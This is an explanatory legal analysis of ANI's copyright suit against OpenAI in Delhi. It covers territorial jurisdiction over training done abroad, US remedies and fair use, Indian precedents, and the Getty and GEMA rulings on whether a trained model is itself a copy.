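The output claim resembles *Neetu Singh* more closely, because people in India receive ChatGPT's answers. The comparison would also help the training claim if the model itself contained ANI's articles, because people in India could then extract them with the right prompts. OpenAI denies that the model contains them.

### Would owners have no remedy?

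The strongest language in *Neetu Singh* is Justice Singh's view that, if Telegram won, copyright owners would be left "completely remediless against the actual infringers". Justice Bansal quoted this sentence, and ANI can use it to argue that a strict territorial rule would let foreign companies copy Indian news with impunity.

Without the names of the Telegram channels' operators, Neetu Singh could not sue them for damages in India or anywhere else. Telegram had the names but refused to release them without an order from a Singapore court. A decision in Telegram's favour would probably have left her without compensation, even though the infringement seemed to be taking place in India.

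ANI knows whom to sue, and under a strict territorial rule it could still bring the output claim in Delhi and an American claim over the training. It would lose only the ability to use Indian copyright law against the training. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI挑战印度版权管辖* (2026), described the issue as whether content owners can sue in the countries where people use a chatbot or only where its developer built and trained it. They may be able to sue in both places, over different acts.

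ANI can reply that a right to sue 12,000 kilometres away is of little use to most publishers. India's Parliament accepted a similar argument when it enacted section 62(2), but that section only lets owners sue in a more convenient court. The strength of ANI's remedy in the United States depends on that country's rules about foreign works, monetary relief and time limits, and on the fair use defence.

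### Suing OpenAI in the United States

Finding a court would be the easiest part of suing in the United States. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so the federal court there could hear a claim against it. OpenAI would struggle to object to that court because, according to the Delhi High Court, OpenAI relied on ChatGPT's terms of use to argue that San Francisco was the proper place for ANI's output claim. American publishers' suits against OpenAI are before a federal court in New York, and ANI's claim might join them there for pretrial proceedings.

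The United States protects ANI's articles because India belongs to the Berne Convention. The owner of an American work must register it with the US Copyright Office, or be refused registration, before suing, but owners of most foreign works need not. OpenAI might argue that an online article counts as an American work because it is published in the United States and India simultaneously. ANI would have a good answer, because the American statute treats a simultaneously published work as American only if the other country's copyright lasts at least as long as American copyright. India's general term, the author's life plus 60 years, is 10 years shorter.

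Registration matters much more for the money an owner can recover. An owner who registered in time can claim statutory damages without proving any loss. These range from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The owner may also recover legal fees. If ANI registered an article neither before the infringement began nor within three months of publication, it would have to prove its actual losses or the profits OpenAI made from copying the article. One agency's share of the profits from a model trained on hundreds of billions of words would be very hard to calculate.

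The largest American settlement over AI and copyright shows the effect of this rule. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books. The settlement covered only books registered in the United States within set time limits. An Indian author whose publisher had never registered the book there would have received nothing, even if Anthropic had downloaded a pirated copy.

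ANI would also have to act soon. A claimant has three years to bring a copyright claim, and most federal courts count from when the owner discovered, or should have discovered, the infringement. ANI offered OpenAI a licence on 3 October 2024, so it would struggle to show that it learned of the copying later. On that basis, time will run out in October 2027 at the latest. OpenAI could argue that the period began earlier, perhaps in late 2022, when ChatGPT became famous, and has already ended. In April 2025, a New York judge refused to dismiss older claims by American newspapers on a similar argument, but ANI could not be sure of the same result.

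Suing in the United States might help ANI obtain evidence. Justice Bansal found that ANI had not identified any article that OpenAI used in training. American courts give each side broad rights to obtain the other's documents before trial, and in the New York litigation OpenAI let the newspapers' lawyers search its training data. ANI could seek similar access. If ANI won, the court could also make orders directly against a company within its territory, so ANI would not have to enforce an Indian judgment abroad.

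### Fair use and an adequate remedy

OpenAI would certainly plead fair use. An American court considers the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the work. It would help OpenAI that ANI's articles are largely factual and were free to read. Two federal judges in San Francisco also ruled for developers in June 2025. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but he did not excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books. In *Kadrey v Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not produced good evidence that its training harmed the market for their books.

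Neither judge would count lost training-licence fees as market harm. That would weaken one of ANI's main arguments in Delhi, that OpenAI pays other publishers for such licences. But Judge Chhabria thought that training without permission would be unlawful in many cases, because a model can flood the market with competing text. A news agency might show such harm if its subscribers began using ChatGPT instead of its reports. ANI could also cite the Munich court's ruling against Suno, although it does not bind American judges.

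ANI would have a better chance with a claim about answers that replace its reports. In Delhi it cited *Associated Press v Meltwater* (2013), in which a New York judge rejected a fair use defence from a service that sent subscribers extracts from news stories. It also cited *Advance Local Media v Cohere*, in which another New York judge refused to dismiss a claim that an AI company's summaries were close enough to news articles to infringe copyright. Both cases concern text that reached customers, so they would help ANI less with a claim about training.

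Even a strong fair use defence would not make the American remedy inadequate in the sense that mattered in *Neetu Singh*, where the plaintiff could not reach the infringers at all. ANI could bring its claim, obtain evidence and receive a judgment, and if it lost, it might be because American law permits the copying. If an unfavourable exception counted as a lack of remedy, a publisher could demand the law of its own country whenever the law where the copying took place protected it less. American copyright owners could make the same argument against an Indian developer who relied on India's fair-dealing exception.

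The more serious objections to the American remedy are practical. A contested copyright suit there can cost millions of dollars, and an owner who never registered its articles cannot recover those costs or claim statutory damages. The argument that owners have no remedy therefore has some force for small publishers, but less for ANI, which valued its licence at 7.5 million dollars and might still find a suit worth the expense.

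So far, ANI has not done better under Indian law either. *OpenAI's Act Of Storing ANI's Works Does Not Amount To Copyright Infringement* (Prasad, 2026) reports that Justice Bansal provisionally found that OpenAI did not infringe copyright by storing the articles.

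## Earlier Indian cases on material made or kept abroad

Neither of the precedents Justice Bansal relied on decided whether Indian copyright covers copying in another country. Indian courts came closer to that question in disputes over pirated cassettes on their way to Nepal and songs on an American social network. In a third case, about defamatory videos, a Delhi judge ordered technology companies to remove material from their networks worldwide. The material in all three cases was made or stored outside India, so it matters which act the court connected with India.

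### Cassettes on their way to Nepal

The Gramophone Company of India sold records and cassettes and owned the copyright in its recordings. Customs officers in Calcutta told the company about a consignment of cassettes that a firm in Singapore had shipped to Sungawa Enterprises in Kathmandu. Nepal has no coast, so the cassettes were waiting at Calcutta port to continue overland. The consignment had broken open, and a substantial number of the cassettes seemed to be pirated.

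The company asked the Registrar of Copyrights to stop them. Section 53 of the Copyright Act, as it then stood, allowed the Registrar to forbid the import of certain copies made outside India, which Customs could then confiscate and give to the copyright owner. When the Registrar did not act quickly, the company went to the Calcutta High Court. A single judge let it inspect the cassettes and told the Registrar to deal with the application within eight weeks. Two judges reversed this order on appeal because they thought goods passing through India to Nepal were not imports. In their view, goods were imported only when they mixed with the other property in the country, an idea they took from an old American tax case.

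In *Gramophone Company of India Ltd. v. Birendra Bahadur Pandey & Ors* (1984), the Supreme Court of India ruled for the company. Justice Chinnappa Reddy held that "import" in sections 51 and 53 means "bringing into India from outside India", even if the goods are only in transit. He relied mainly on the wording of section 53, which dealt with copies made outside India, so importing them meant bringing them in. The section did not require the importer to intend to sell them in India. He also noted that section 52 listed no exception for goods on their way to another country.

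Section 51 makes it an infringement to import infringing copies, and section 53 gave the owner a way to stop such copies at the border. Because Justice Reddy gave "import" the same meaning in both, a trader could infringe Indian copyright by taking pirated cassettes through Calcutta without selling any there. He restored the single judge's order, which required the Registrar to hear everyone affected before deciding whether these cassettes infringed.

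Justice Reddy did not identify who duplicated the recordings, and did not need to, because section 53 covered copies "which if made in India would infringe copyright". The Registrar therefore had to ask whether someone making the cassettes in India would have infringed copyright. Parliament would hardly have needed this hypothetical test if duplicating the recordings in Singapore already infringed Indian copyright.

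If a factory in Singapore had duplicated 10,000 of the company's cassettes, sold 6,000 locally and shipped 4,000 through Calcutta, Indian law would have applied under the ruling only to the 4,000, and only once they entered India. Duplicating any of the cassettes in Singapore would not have infringed Indian copyright, so the company would have needed Singapore law to challenge it.

ANI can point out that the hypothetical test is no longer in the Act. In 2012 Parliament replaced section 53 with a procedure in which owners notify customs. The new section excludes goods in transit, so customs could not use it to stop the same consignment today. But section 51 still covers import, and the old wording is still good evidence of what Parliament assumed about foreign copying when it passed the Act in 1957.

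The import rule does not directly help ANI's training claim, because its articles were leaving India. If a server in Mumbai sent them to Virginia, that was an export, which section 51 does not list as an infringing act. The pages sent were also lawful copies belonging to ANI or its subscribers. The rule could matter if OpenAI brought an infringing copy back to India, which raises the question of whether a trained model is one. Justice Reddy was dealing with goods in a dock, so a court would also have to decide whether data arriving by cable counts as an import.

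### Treaties and an unclear statute

Nepal's right to move goods across India made the case more difficult. Both countries had signed a 1965 convention on trade by landlocked states, and a treaty between them guaranteed transit for goods going to Nepal. If "import" included transit, the Copyright Act might have seemed to conflict with India's commitments to Nepal.

Justice Reddy found no conflict. The 1965 convention let a transit country take measures under other general treaties to protect literary and artistic property, and the treaty with Nepal contained a similar exception. The Berne Convention was such a treaty, and its Article 16 provides for the seizure of infringing copies. He thought it "remarkable" that the 1965 convention treated illicit trade in such property like trade in narcotics and arms.

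He also said that Indian courts may apply rules of international law without a statute that adopts them, unless the rules conflict with an Act of Parliament, in which case the Act prevails. But judges should first try, within legitimate limits, to interpret the Act in a way that avoids a conflict. He quoted an earlier Supreme Court decision, *Tractoroexport v Tarapore*, on the presumption that Parliament does not claim jurisdiction beyond "the limits established by the common consent of nations". This presumption applies only if the statute is ambiguous.

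OpenAI could use this passage before the Division Bench. Sections 14 and 51 do not specify where copying must take place, so OpenAI could argue that they are ambiguous and ask the judges to presume that Parliament left copying in the United States to American law. The passage has more authority than anything in *Neetu Singh* because the Delhi High Court must follow the Supreme Court on points of law.

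ANI has two answers. First, the presumption applies only if the wider reading would break an international rule, and the copyright treaties contain no clear rule for text that crosses a border. Many countries also apply some of their laws to foreign conduct that causes harm at home, so the "common consent of nations" may not forbid India to regulate the use of Indian news abroad. Second, Justice Reddy chose the broader meaning of an undefined word because so many countries valued copyright.

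The first answer is better, and it probably prevents OpenAI from winning on the presumption alone. The second helps ANI less because the broader meaning of "import" still required the cassettes to enter India. Justice Reddy could therefore protect the copyright owner generously without applying the Act to anything that happened in Singapore.

### Songs on MySpace

Super Cassettes, the Indian music company better known as T-Series, owned rights in more than 100,000 songs. MySpace, an American social network, launched an Indian version of its website in about 2007. Its users uploaded Super Cassettes' songs and videos without permission. MySpace stored the files, converted them to a format that worked on its site and showed advertisements alongside them. The companies discussed a licence but did not agree on one, and Super Cassettes sued in Delhi in 2008.

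It made two copyright claims. The first was that MySpace had itself copied the songs by storing them on its servers. The second relied on section 51(a)(ii), which makes it an infringement to let others use "any place" for profit to communicate a work to the public unlawfully. A person who did not know, and had no reasonable ground to believe, that the communication was unlawful has a defence. The first claim is closer to ANI's training claim because it concerns storage, while the second depends on what the public can see or hear.

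A single judge granted an injunction in July 2011, but only on the second claim. BananaIP (2011), an Indian law firm, reported that he interpreted "any place" to include space on the web. He was not persuaded at that stage that MySpace had infringed directly, and wanted evidence on that claim at trial.

MySpace had objected that it stored and processed the songs in the United States. The Centre for Internet & Society, a research organisation that later joined the appeal, did not list jurisdiction among the central issues, though it noted that MySpace had disputed it. The judge must have rejected the objection, at least provisionally, to grant an injunction. According to the Division Bench's later summary, he gave weight to MySpace's Indian office, which altered the works and inserted advertisements aimed at Indian users. He treated this as evidence that MySpace knew about the infringement.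 The summary does not mention any finding by him that storing the songs on American servers was copying in India.

In *Myspace Inc. v. Super Cassettes Industries Ltd* (2016), Justices Bhat and Sharma, who also decided *Blueberry Books*, set the injunction aside on appeal. Justice Bhat held that a website infringes under section 51(a)(ii) only if it knows, or has reason to believe, that particular files infringe; general awareness of piracy is not enough. He also held that websites hosting other people's material could rely on a protection in the Information Technology Act. The new order required Super Cassettes to identify each song and its web address, after which MySpace had 36 hours to remove it.

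Super Cassettes, represented by Amit Sibal, later OpenAI's counsel, argued that MySpace infringed directly by copying the songs to its servers and storing them there. If the judges had accepted that argument, they might have had to decide where the storage took place. But Justice Bhat said that the appeal concerned only section 51(a)(ii), so he left the claim about MySpace's own copying for trial. He therefore did not decide whether storage abroad could infringe Indian copyright, and he did not say in his judgment where MySpace's servers were.

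ANI can cite both rulings against any suggestion that foreign companies are exempt, because they applied the Indian Act to a website run by an American company. But both concerned songs that reached the public in India, so *MySpace*, like *Neetu Singh*, helps ANI's output claim more than its training claim.

Justice Bhat also wrote that if India made websites strictly liable, they could "conveniently migrate" to countries with less rigorous laws, and Indians would still be able to see the content. He used this as a reason to limit websites' liability, while Justice Bansal used the fear of evasion to support applying the Act to training abroad. Since the risk that companies will move their servers can support either a milder law or a wider one, it is not evidence of which one Parliament enacted.

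A remark in the appeal judgment may help ANI if OpenAI relies on the exceptions for temporary copies. Justice Bhat thought that "transient or incidental" storage included cached data, which a computer keeps briefly to work faster, but not files that a website keeps for people to search at any time. On that view, a training dataset is more like the stored files, though a web server's momentary copy of a page is more like cached data. The remark was not necessary to the decision because Justice Bhat had said the 2012 exceptions did not apply to the dispute.

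### A worldwide order over videos uploaded from India

Swami Ramdev is a yoga teacher and the public face of Patanjali Ayurved, a company that sells food and herbal medicines. The Delhi High Court had restrained publication of *Godman to Tycoon*, a book about him by Priyanka Pathak Narain, after finding that it contained prima facie defamatory material. Barata's *Ramdev v. Facebook, Inc. (2019)* describes the dispute that followed over online videos about the book. Ramdev and Patanjali asked the court to make Facebook, Google and Twitter remove the videos. The companies were willing to block them for users in India but refused to remove them worldwide, partly because defamation law differs from country to country.

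The complaint in *Swami Ramdev & Anr. vs Facebook, Inc. & Ors* (2019) was about the publication of defamatory material, and no one accused the companies of infringing copyright. Justice Prathiba M. Singh, who decided *Neetu Singh* about three years later, based her order on section 79 of the Information Technology Act, which protects companies that host other people's material. A company loses this protection if it learns of unlawful material on a computer resource it controls and does not promptly remove "that material on that resource".

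The main question was what "that resource" meant. Justice Singh reasoned that a person who uploads a video from India puts it on the company's whole network, so the company must remove it from the whole network. Kini (2019), in *Indian Courts Can Pass Global Injunctions To Block Web Contents*, quotes her conclusion that such material "ought to be disabled or blocked globally". The companies had to block videos uploaded from other countries only for users in India, as AZB & Partners' *Delhi High Court Issues a Global Injunction Order Against Intermediary Platforms* (2019) explains.

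If one person had uploaded a video from Delhi and another had uploaded the same video from London, both to one server in California, Facebook would have had to delete the Delhi file worldwide but could have left the London file available outside India. It would have made no difference that both files were about the same Indian man and did the same damage to his reputation in India. The worldwide part of the order therefore required an act in India, in this case the upload, and not just an Indian subject.

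The case is awkward for ANI because Justice Singh relied on the place of upload. If she had reasoned from the Indian origin or effects of the material, ANI could have used her approach to connect copies of Indian articles on American servers with India. The statute she was applying also has an express rule for some conduct abroad, while the Copyright Act lacks such a rule.

The decision also has limited authority because it is under appeal. When Facebook's appeal first came up in 2019, Justices Muralidhar and Talwant Singh admitted it immediately, and one of them remarked that "No Court has decided it (the issues) yet", according to Bar and Bench's *Global disabling of social media posts*. They refused to suspend the order, but Ramdev's lawyers promised not to start contempt proceedings, so Facebook faced little immediate risk if it did not comply.

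Google and Twitter also appealed. All three appeals were still pending on 21 March 2022. That day, in *Facebook, Inc vs Swami Ramdev & Ors*, Justice Shakdher (2022) kept the arrangement about contempt in force until the appeals ended and listed them for 10 May 2022. It is unclear whether the court has decided them since.

### A user's upload and a crawler's download

ANI could argue that if uploading a file from India to a server abroad is an act in India, a foreign crawler's download from an Indian server should be one too, because the two transfers work the same way. When a user in Delhi uploads a video to Facebook, or a crawler in Virginia fetches an ANI report from a server in Mumbai, a machine in India sends packets to a computer in the United States, which stores a copy.

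The two transfers are technically comparable, but different people start them. The user in Delhi chooses a video and sends it, whereas the crawler's operator chooses to fetch the report and the server in Mumbai only responds. If that response counts as an upload from India, the uploader is ANI or its hosting company, not OpenAI.

The user's upload is also part of the wrong. A person who uploads a defamatory video starts publishing it, and one who uploads a pirated song to MySpace starts communicating it to the public. But accessing ANI's articles, the first step in Justice Bansal's chain, is not itself an infringement. A court can more easily attach legal consequences to events abroad when they began with an unlawful act in India.

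Another part of Justice Singh's ruling gives ANI a better argument. According to Kini, Justice Singh thought Indian courts could make worldwide orders if the upload took place in India or if the data was "located in India on a computer resource". If ANI kept its reports on a server in Mumbai, they would already meet the second condition before a crawler copied them, no matter who started the download.

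But the data in Mumbai would be ANI's own lawful copy, which ANI does not want removed. ANI objects to a different copy, on a disk that OpenAI controls in the United States. Justice Singh's reasoning about a single network does not easily cover that disk either. Facebook's users put their videos on Facebook's network, which then made them available worldwide, whereas OpenAI took text from ANI's website and stored it on a separate system that the public cannot open.

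The comparison would be much closer if a person in India had sent OpenAI the articles. If, for example, an employee of a Chennai newspaper had uploaded 2,000 ANI reports to OpenAI for training without ANI's permission, ANI could identify a human act in India that sent its works abroad. It would still have to show that the employee reproduced the reports in India or that OpenAI was responsible for what the employee did. Nothing so far suggests that OpenAI obtained ANI's articles this way.

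*Swami Ramdev* helps ANI more on remedy than on infringement. If ANI proved an infringement under Indian law, the decision would support an order requiring OpenAI to delete copies on foreign servers, unless the Division Bench overturns that decision. But a court's power to order deletion abroad does not show that making the copies there infringed Indian copyright.

### What these courts placed in India

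The Supreme Court applied the Copyright Act to the cassettes because they had entered India. In the MySpace case, the judges considered songs that a website made available to the public in India and left the claim about MySpace's own copying for trial. Justice Singh based her worldwide order on uploads from India.

As far as the reported reasoning shows, no court in these cases held that a reproduction took place in India because the source material was Indian. The argument could have arisen in two of them, since the Gramophone Company and Super Cassettes were Indian businesses with Indian catalogues. But the Gramophone Company asked only for an order against import, and the MySpace appeal did not include the claim about storage, so neither court had to decide the point. The Division Bench in ANI's case is therefore free to accept the argument, but these earlier decisions would not support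 it.

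## Getty Images and GEMA: whether the model itself is a copy

None of the earlier Indian cases gives ANI a firm basis for applying Indian law to a copy made in Virginia. Copyright owners in Britain and Germany have argued that the finished model is itself a copy of the works used to train it, which does not require domestic law to cover the training. A developer could train a model in Virginia, install it on a server in Frankfurt and let people download it to laptops in London and Pune. If the model contains a news report, each of those machines holds a copy, and German, British and Indian law can each apply to the copy on its own territory.

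Courts in London and Munich ruled on versions of this argument a week apart in November 2025. Getty Images lost in London, while GEMA, a German society that manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers, won in Munich.

### Why Getty gave up its claim about training

Getty sued Stability AI in January 2023 over Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. It alleged that Stability had scraped millions of its photographs and copied them to train the model. Stability admitted using at least some of them, but said it had done so on Amazon's cloud computers outside the United Kingdom.

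Stability tried to have the training claim thrown out before trial, but Justice Joanna Smith refused. Getty dropped the claim during the June 2025 trial, shortly before closing submissions. According to the High Court of Justice's trial judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Getty had by then accepted that it had no evidence of training in the United Kingdom. Getty also dropped its claim about the pictures the model produced, because Stability had blocked the prompts used to generate Getty's examples. ANI's training claim could also fail on the evidence at trial.

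In December 2025 Justice Smith dismissed the abandoned claims but had the order record that Getty had given them up. She explained in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court of Justice, 2025) that she did not want anyone to suggest later, "whether in the UK or elsewhere", that the court had decided them. So when Professor Scaria cited Getty's withdrawal in Delhi, he was citing a claimant's concession about its evidence, not a ruling on the reach of copyright law.

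The Delhi judgment also gives the wrong citation for the case. The trial judgment of 4 November 2025 is EWHC 2863 (Ch), but the Delhi judgment cites EWHC 38 (Ch) of 2025. That is the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images and others -v- Stability AI* (2025), a ruling of 14 January on who could sue. A photographer's company had tried to represent all the copyright owners who had given Getty exclusive licences, probably more than 50,000 people. Stability objected successfully, but Justice Smith let Getty continue without adding those owners to the suit. The January ruling came five months before Getty dropped its training claim, so it cannot support any statement about the withdrawal or about whether a model is a copy.

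Three days after his judgment, Justice Bansal corrected a similar mistake in paragraph 80, where he had named *Bartz v Anthropic* instead of *Kadrey v Meta*. The Delhi High Court's correcting order does not mention Getty. The wrong number does not affect his reasoning, since Getty did withdraw the claim, but lawyers who look it up will find a ruling about something else.

### Importing a model into Britain

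Getty kept a claim that did not depend on where Stability had trained the model. Under sections 22 and 23 of Britain's copyright statute, a person infringes by importing or distributing an "article" that is an infringing copy, if they know or have reason to believe it is one. Under section 27(3), an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. India's old import rule used a similar hypothetical test.

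Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion did not contain its photographs but argued that the model was still an infringing copy. It said that Stability had stored copies of the photographs during training, that this storage would have infringed copyright if done in Britain, and that making the model there would therefore have infringed copyright too.

Stability replied that an "article" had to be a physical object, so a downloaded file could not be one. Justice Smith disagreed. The statute treats electronic storage "in any medium" as copying, and she saw no reason to protect a copy on a disk but not one sent over the internet. She also accepted that a download into Britain counts as an import. She described cloud storage as having no physical form, which is technically inaccurate because the data is always stored on physical machines. This did not affect her decision, but the location of those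 machines would matter in a dispute over where a copy is.

Getty lost on the meaning of "infringing copy". Justice Smith held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work. She relied on *Sony v Ball* (2004), where an English judge ruled that a memory chip was an infringing copy during the fraction of a second when it contained copied data. Stable Diffusion's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, had never contained a photograph. She called them "purely the product of the patterns and features" the model had learned.

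An expert witness, Professor Brox, supported this by comparing sizes. One training dataset takes up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of the early versions take up 3.44 gigabytes, roughly 64,000 times less. The model therefore could not have stored every picture, but it could still have stored a few. The experts on both sides agreed that such models sometimes produce near-identical copies of training pictures, probably because the same picture appears many times in the data. But Getty did not allege that this had happened to its photographs, and Justice Smith saw no evidence that it had.

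Getty's counsel also argued that developers could otherwise avoid British copyright by copying abroad and importing the result. Justice Smith rejected this argument because, if a model is not an infringing copy, Parliament cannot have meant the import rule to cover it. In Delhi, Justice Bansal found a similar fear of evasion persuasive.

She would have decided most of the remaining issues for Getty. People in Britain had downloaded the model many times, perhaps millions, and Stability was responsible for distributing the later versions. Stability also had reason to know that it had used works scraped without permission. The claim over those versions therefore failed only because the model was not a copy.

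Justice Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, saying that no court had considered the point before and that reasonable lawyers could disagree about it. *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, a 2026 analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reported that Getty was to argue its case before the Court of Appeal in the week the analysis came out. It is unclear whether the court has ruled. If Getty wins, a model could be an infringing copy because of how its developer trained it, and copyright owners would not have to prove that it memorised anything.

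### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* names three of them: "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach, "Männer" by Herbert Grönemeyer and "Über den Wolken" by Reinhard Mey. GEMA said OpenAI had used the lyrics to train GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that both models had memorised them. ChatGPT answered simple prompts from users with large parts of the lyrics word for word.

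On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court rejected OpenAI's argument that its models held only statistical correlations. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich*, the judges relied on a systematic comparison showing that ChatGPT's answers matched the training data. They held that the models contained the lyrics in a reproducible form, and that this memorisation was itself a reproduction under copyright law. They also held that ChatGPT's answers were further reproductions, even where it had changed the words slightly.

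The judges also rejected the idea that users were responsible because they had typed the prompts. According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, which draws on the court's press release, OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the models and run them. A user who only asks for a song's lyrics contributes very little to the result. The judges might have decided this point differently if GEMA had pasted in half a song and asked ChatGPT to finish it.

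OpenAI relied on the exception for text and data mining in German law. According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025), the court accepted that the exception covered copying to prepare the training data but not the training of the model itself. This distinction fits memorised text because a developer may copy lyrics to analyse them, but a model that can repeat a whole song has kept more than the results of an analysis.

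Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the court granted an injunction and upheld claims for information and damages, but dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. Bar and Bench's *Law and ChatGPT* adds that the judges found OpenAI at least negligent, because it had known about the risk of memorisation since 2021 or earlier. The judges refused OpenAI's request for six months to comply.

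### The connection with Germany

The order shows how a national court can deal with a model trained elsewhere. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court ordered OpenAI not to reproduce the lyrics and not to store them on any infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI would breach that order by keeping a copy of GPT-4o in a Frankfurt data centre. The storage ban does not cover an identical copy in Virginia, but an answer that repeats "Atemlos" to a user in Berlin may still infringe the songwriter's rights in Germany.

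The same court distinguished more explicitly between the countries where copying took place in its July 2026 ruling against Suno, which GEMA had also sued. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) quotes a summary that lists reproduction for training in the United States and reproduction "through memorisation in the model in Germany" as separate infringements. Justice Bansal had relied on a single chain of events, but the Munich judges looked for an infringement in each country and applied American law to the training. Their method requires more evidence, but it avoids applying German law to copying in America.

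OpenAI may still overturn the GEMA ruling on appeal. Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. The first court saw no need to refer it to the European Union's Court of Justice, according to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025), but the appeal judges could do so. The Court of Justice is already considering a related case about Google's chatbot, Gemini. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that one of the court's advisers has suggested Google could be liable for answers that infringe copyright. The adviser's opinion does not bind the court, but the court's ruling could affect how German judges treat ChatGPT's answers.

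### How far the two rulings conflict

| | *Getty Images v Stability AI* | *GEMA v OpenAI* |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Photographs and films | Lyrics of nine songs |
| Did the owner say the model contained them? | No | Yes |
| Evidence of memorisation | None for the works in the case | Answers matching the training data |
| Is the model a copy? | No | Yes, of those lyrics |
| Link with the country | Downloads in Britain | The order covers storage in Germany |
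| Appeal | Court of Appeal | Munich Higher Regional Court |

Justice Smith held in Getty that a model which has never contained a work is not a copy of it, while the Munich judges found that OpenAI's models did contain the lyrics. The English and Munich courts therefore disagree less than The Freelance suggested when it said that Munich's Suno ruling "directly contradicted" the Getty judgment. An English judge could follow Getty and still find that a model is an infringing copy of a song it can reproduce. Justice Smith's remarks about patterns suggest that she would want strong evidence, but she did not have to decide whether a model that had memorised a photograph would be an infringing copy of it.

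Guadamuz has a more basic objection to the Munich reasoning. In TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, he accepts that models can memorise text but dislikes the word "storage". He points out that copyright owners have an exclusive right over reproduction, not memorisation, so what matters is whether the model can reproduce the work. His view would also change where infringement occurs. If only the answer is a copy, an owner has to look for infringement where the model produces the answer or where the user receives it. If the model is a copy too, the owner can also sue where the model is stored, even before anyone prompts it.

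The Munich court has the better argument when a short prompt produces a long text. An eight-word request cannot supply the 250 words of a song, so most of the wording must come from the model. In the Suno case, the judges compared a model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail but still contain the picture or the music. The comparison weakens as the prompt gets longer, or if the model produces the text only once in several thousand attempts.

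### ChatGPT users in India

People in India who use ChatGPT receive its answers, not a copy of the model. Stability's similar service, DreamStudio, let people in Britain generate pictures on computers abroad. Getty accepted that using it did not bring a copy of the model into Britain. Justice Smith added that such remote services could never infringe under the import rule, whatever the correct meaning of "infringing copy". The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) pointed out that a ruling for Getty would still have left Stability free to offer web-based versions.

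The same reasoning would defeat an Indian claim that OpenAI imports its model when somebody in Delhi uses ChatGPT. GEMA's argument about storage would not solve ANI's territorial problem either. If GPT-4o contained an ANI report, every data centre that held the model would hold a copy of the report, but OpenAI told the Delhi court that those data centres were outside India.

The position would change if OpenAI installed the model on a server in Mumbai, perhaps to answer Indian users faster. Storing an ANI report in the model would then be reproduction in India, and OpenAI would need a defence such as fair dealing. It could argue that the model was still in a closed space, as Justice Bansal said of the training data. ANI would reply that OpenAI was using it to answer the public's questions. Neither side would have to argue about Virginia, but the claim would cover only the copy in Mumbai,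 not the earlier training.

ANI has another argument that doesn't require the model to be in India. In the Suno case, the Munich court treated offering the model as a separate communication of the songs to the public. Section 2(ff) of the Indian Act defines communication to the public as making a work available to be seen, heard or otherwise enjoyed, whether or not anyone does so. If anyone in Delhi could obtain a particular ANI report with a simple prompt, ANI could say that OpenAI was making the report available in India. OpenAI would reply that it offers ChatGPT to answer questions, not to supply a library of articles. This argument is closer to the output claim than to the training claim, and it depends on proof that users can obtain the report.

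### Models that people download

A downloadable model is much easier to connect with India. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download and run. A programmer in Pune who downloads one copies the whole file in India. If the model contained an ANI report, the programmer would also reproduce the report there, and ANI could argue that OpenAI had authorised this from abroad. Unlike an order to copy something in Virginia, this authorisation would concern copying in India, which the Act clearly covers.

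ANI could also argue that the download was an import. The Getty judgment could help ANI, because it treats an electronic file as something a person can import. Section 51 lets a person import one copy of a work for private and domestic use, which might protect the programmer at home but not a company that downloads the model for its business.

Getty's main argument would be harder to make in India than in Britain. It relied on a British provision under which an article can be an infringing copy because of how it was made. Section 2(m) of the Indian Act defines an infringing copy of a literary work as "a reproduction" made or imported in breach of the Act. A model that learned from ANI's reports without retaining any of them does not easily fit that definition. Even if Getty wins its appeal, ANI would probably still have to show that the downloaded model contained text from its reports.

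Fair dealing would also be a weaker defence for a developer that publishes its model's weights. Justice Bansal called the training private because OpenAI kept the articles to itself. If a published model contains an article, the developer has given that article to everyone who downloads the weights.

### What ANI would have to prove

Justice Bansal provisionally thought that ChatGPT had retrieved ANI's articles from the web and not from memory. To show memorisation, ANI would have to start with reports that it published well before the model's training ended, such as one from 2021, and switch off web search. An answer copied from a live page would not show whether the model's weights contain the article.

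The prompts should be short and contain little of the report. For example, ANI could give the model a headline and date and ask for the full text, or give it the first paragraph and ask it to continue. If the model then reproduced the next six paragraphs accurately, they would probably have come from its weights, which would be good evidence that it contained the report. This would be weaker evidence for the output claim, though, because ordinary readers do not use ChatGPT that way and OpenAI could argue that the prompt caused the copying.

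The matching text must also be ANI's own expression and long enough to rule out coincidence. This is harder to show for news reports than for song lyrics, because a match between news reports has more plausible explanations. Many reports contain official statements, quotations and stock phrases that other agencies also print, and two reporters at the same press conference may write similar sentences.

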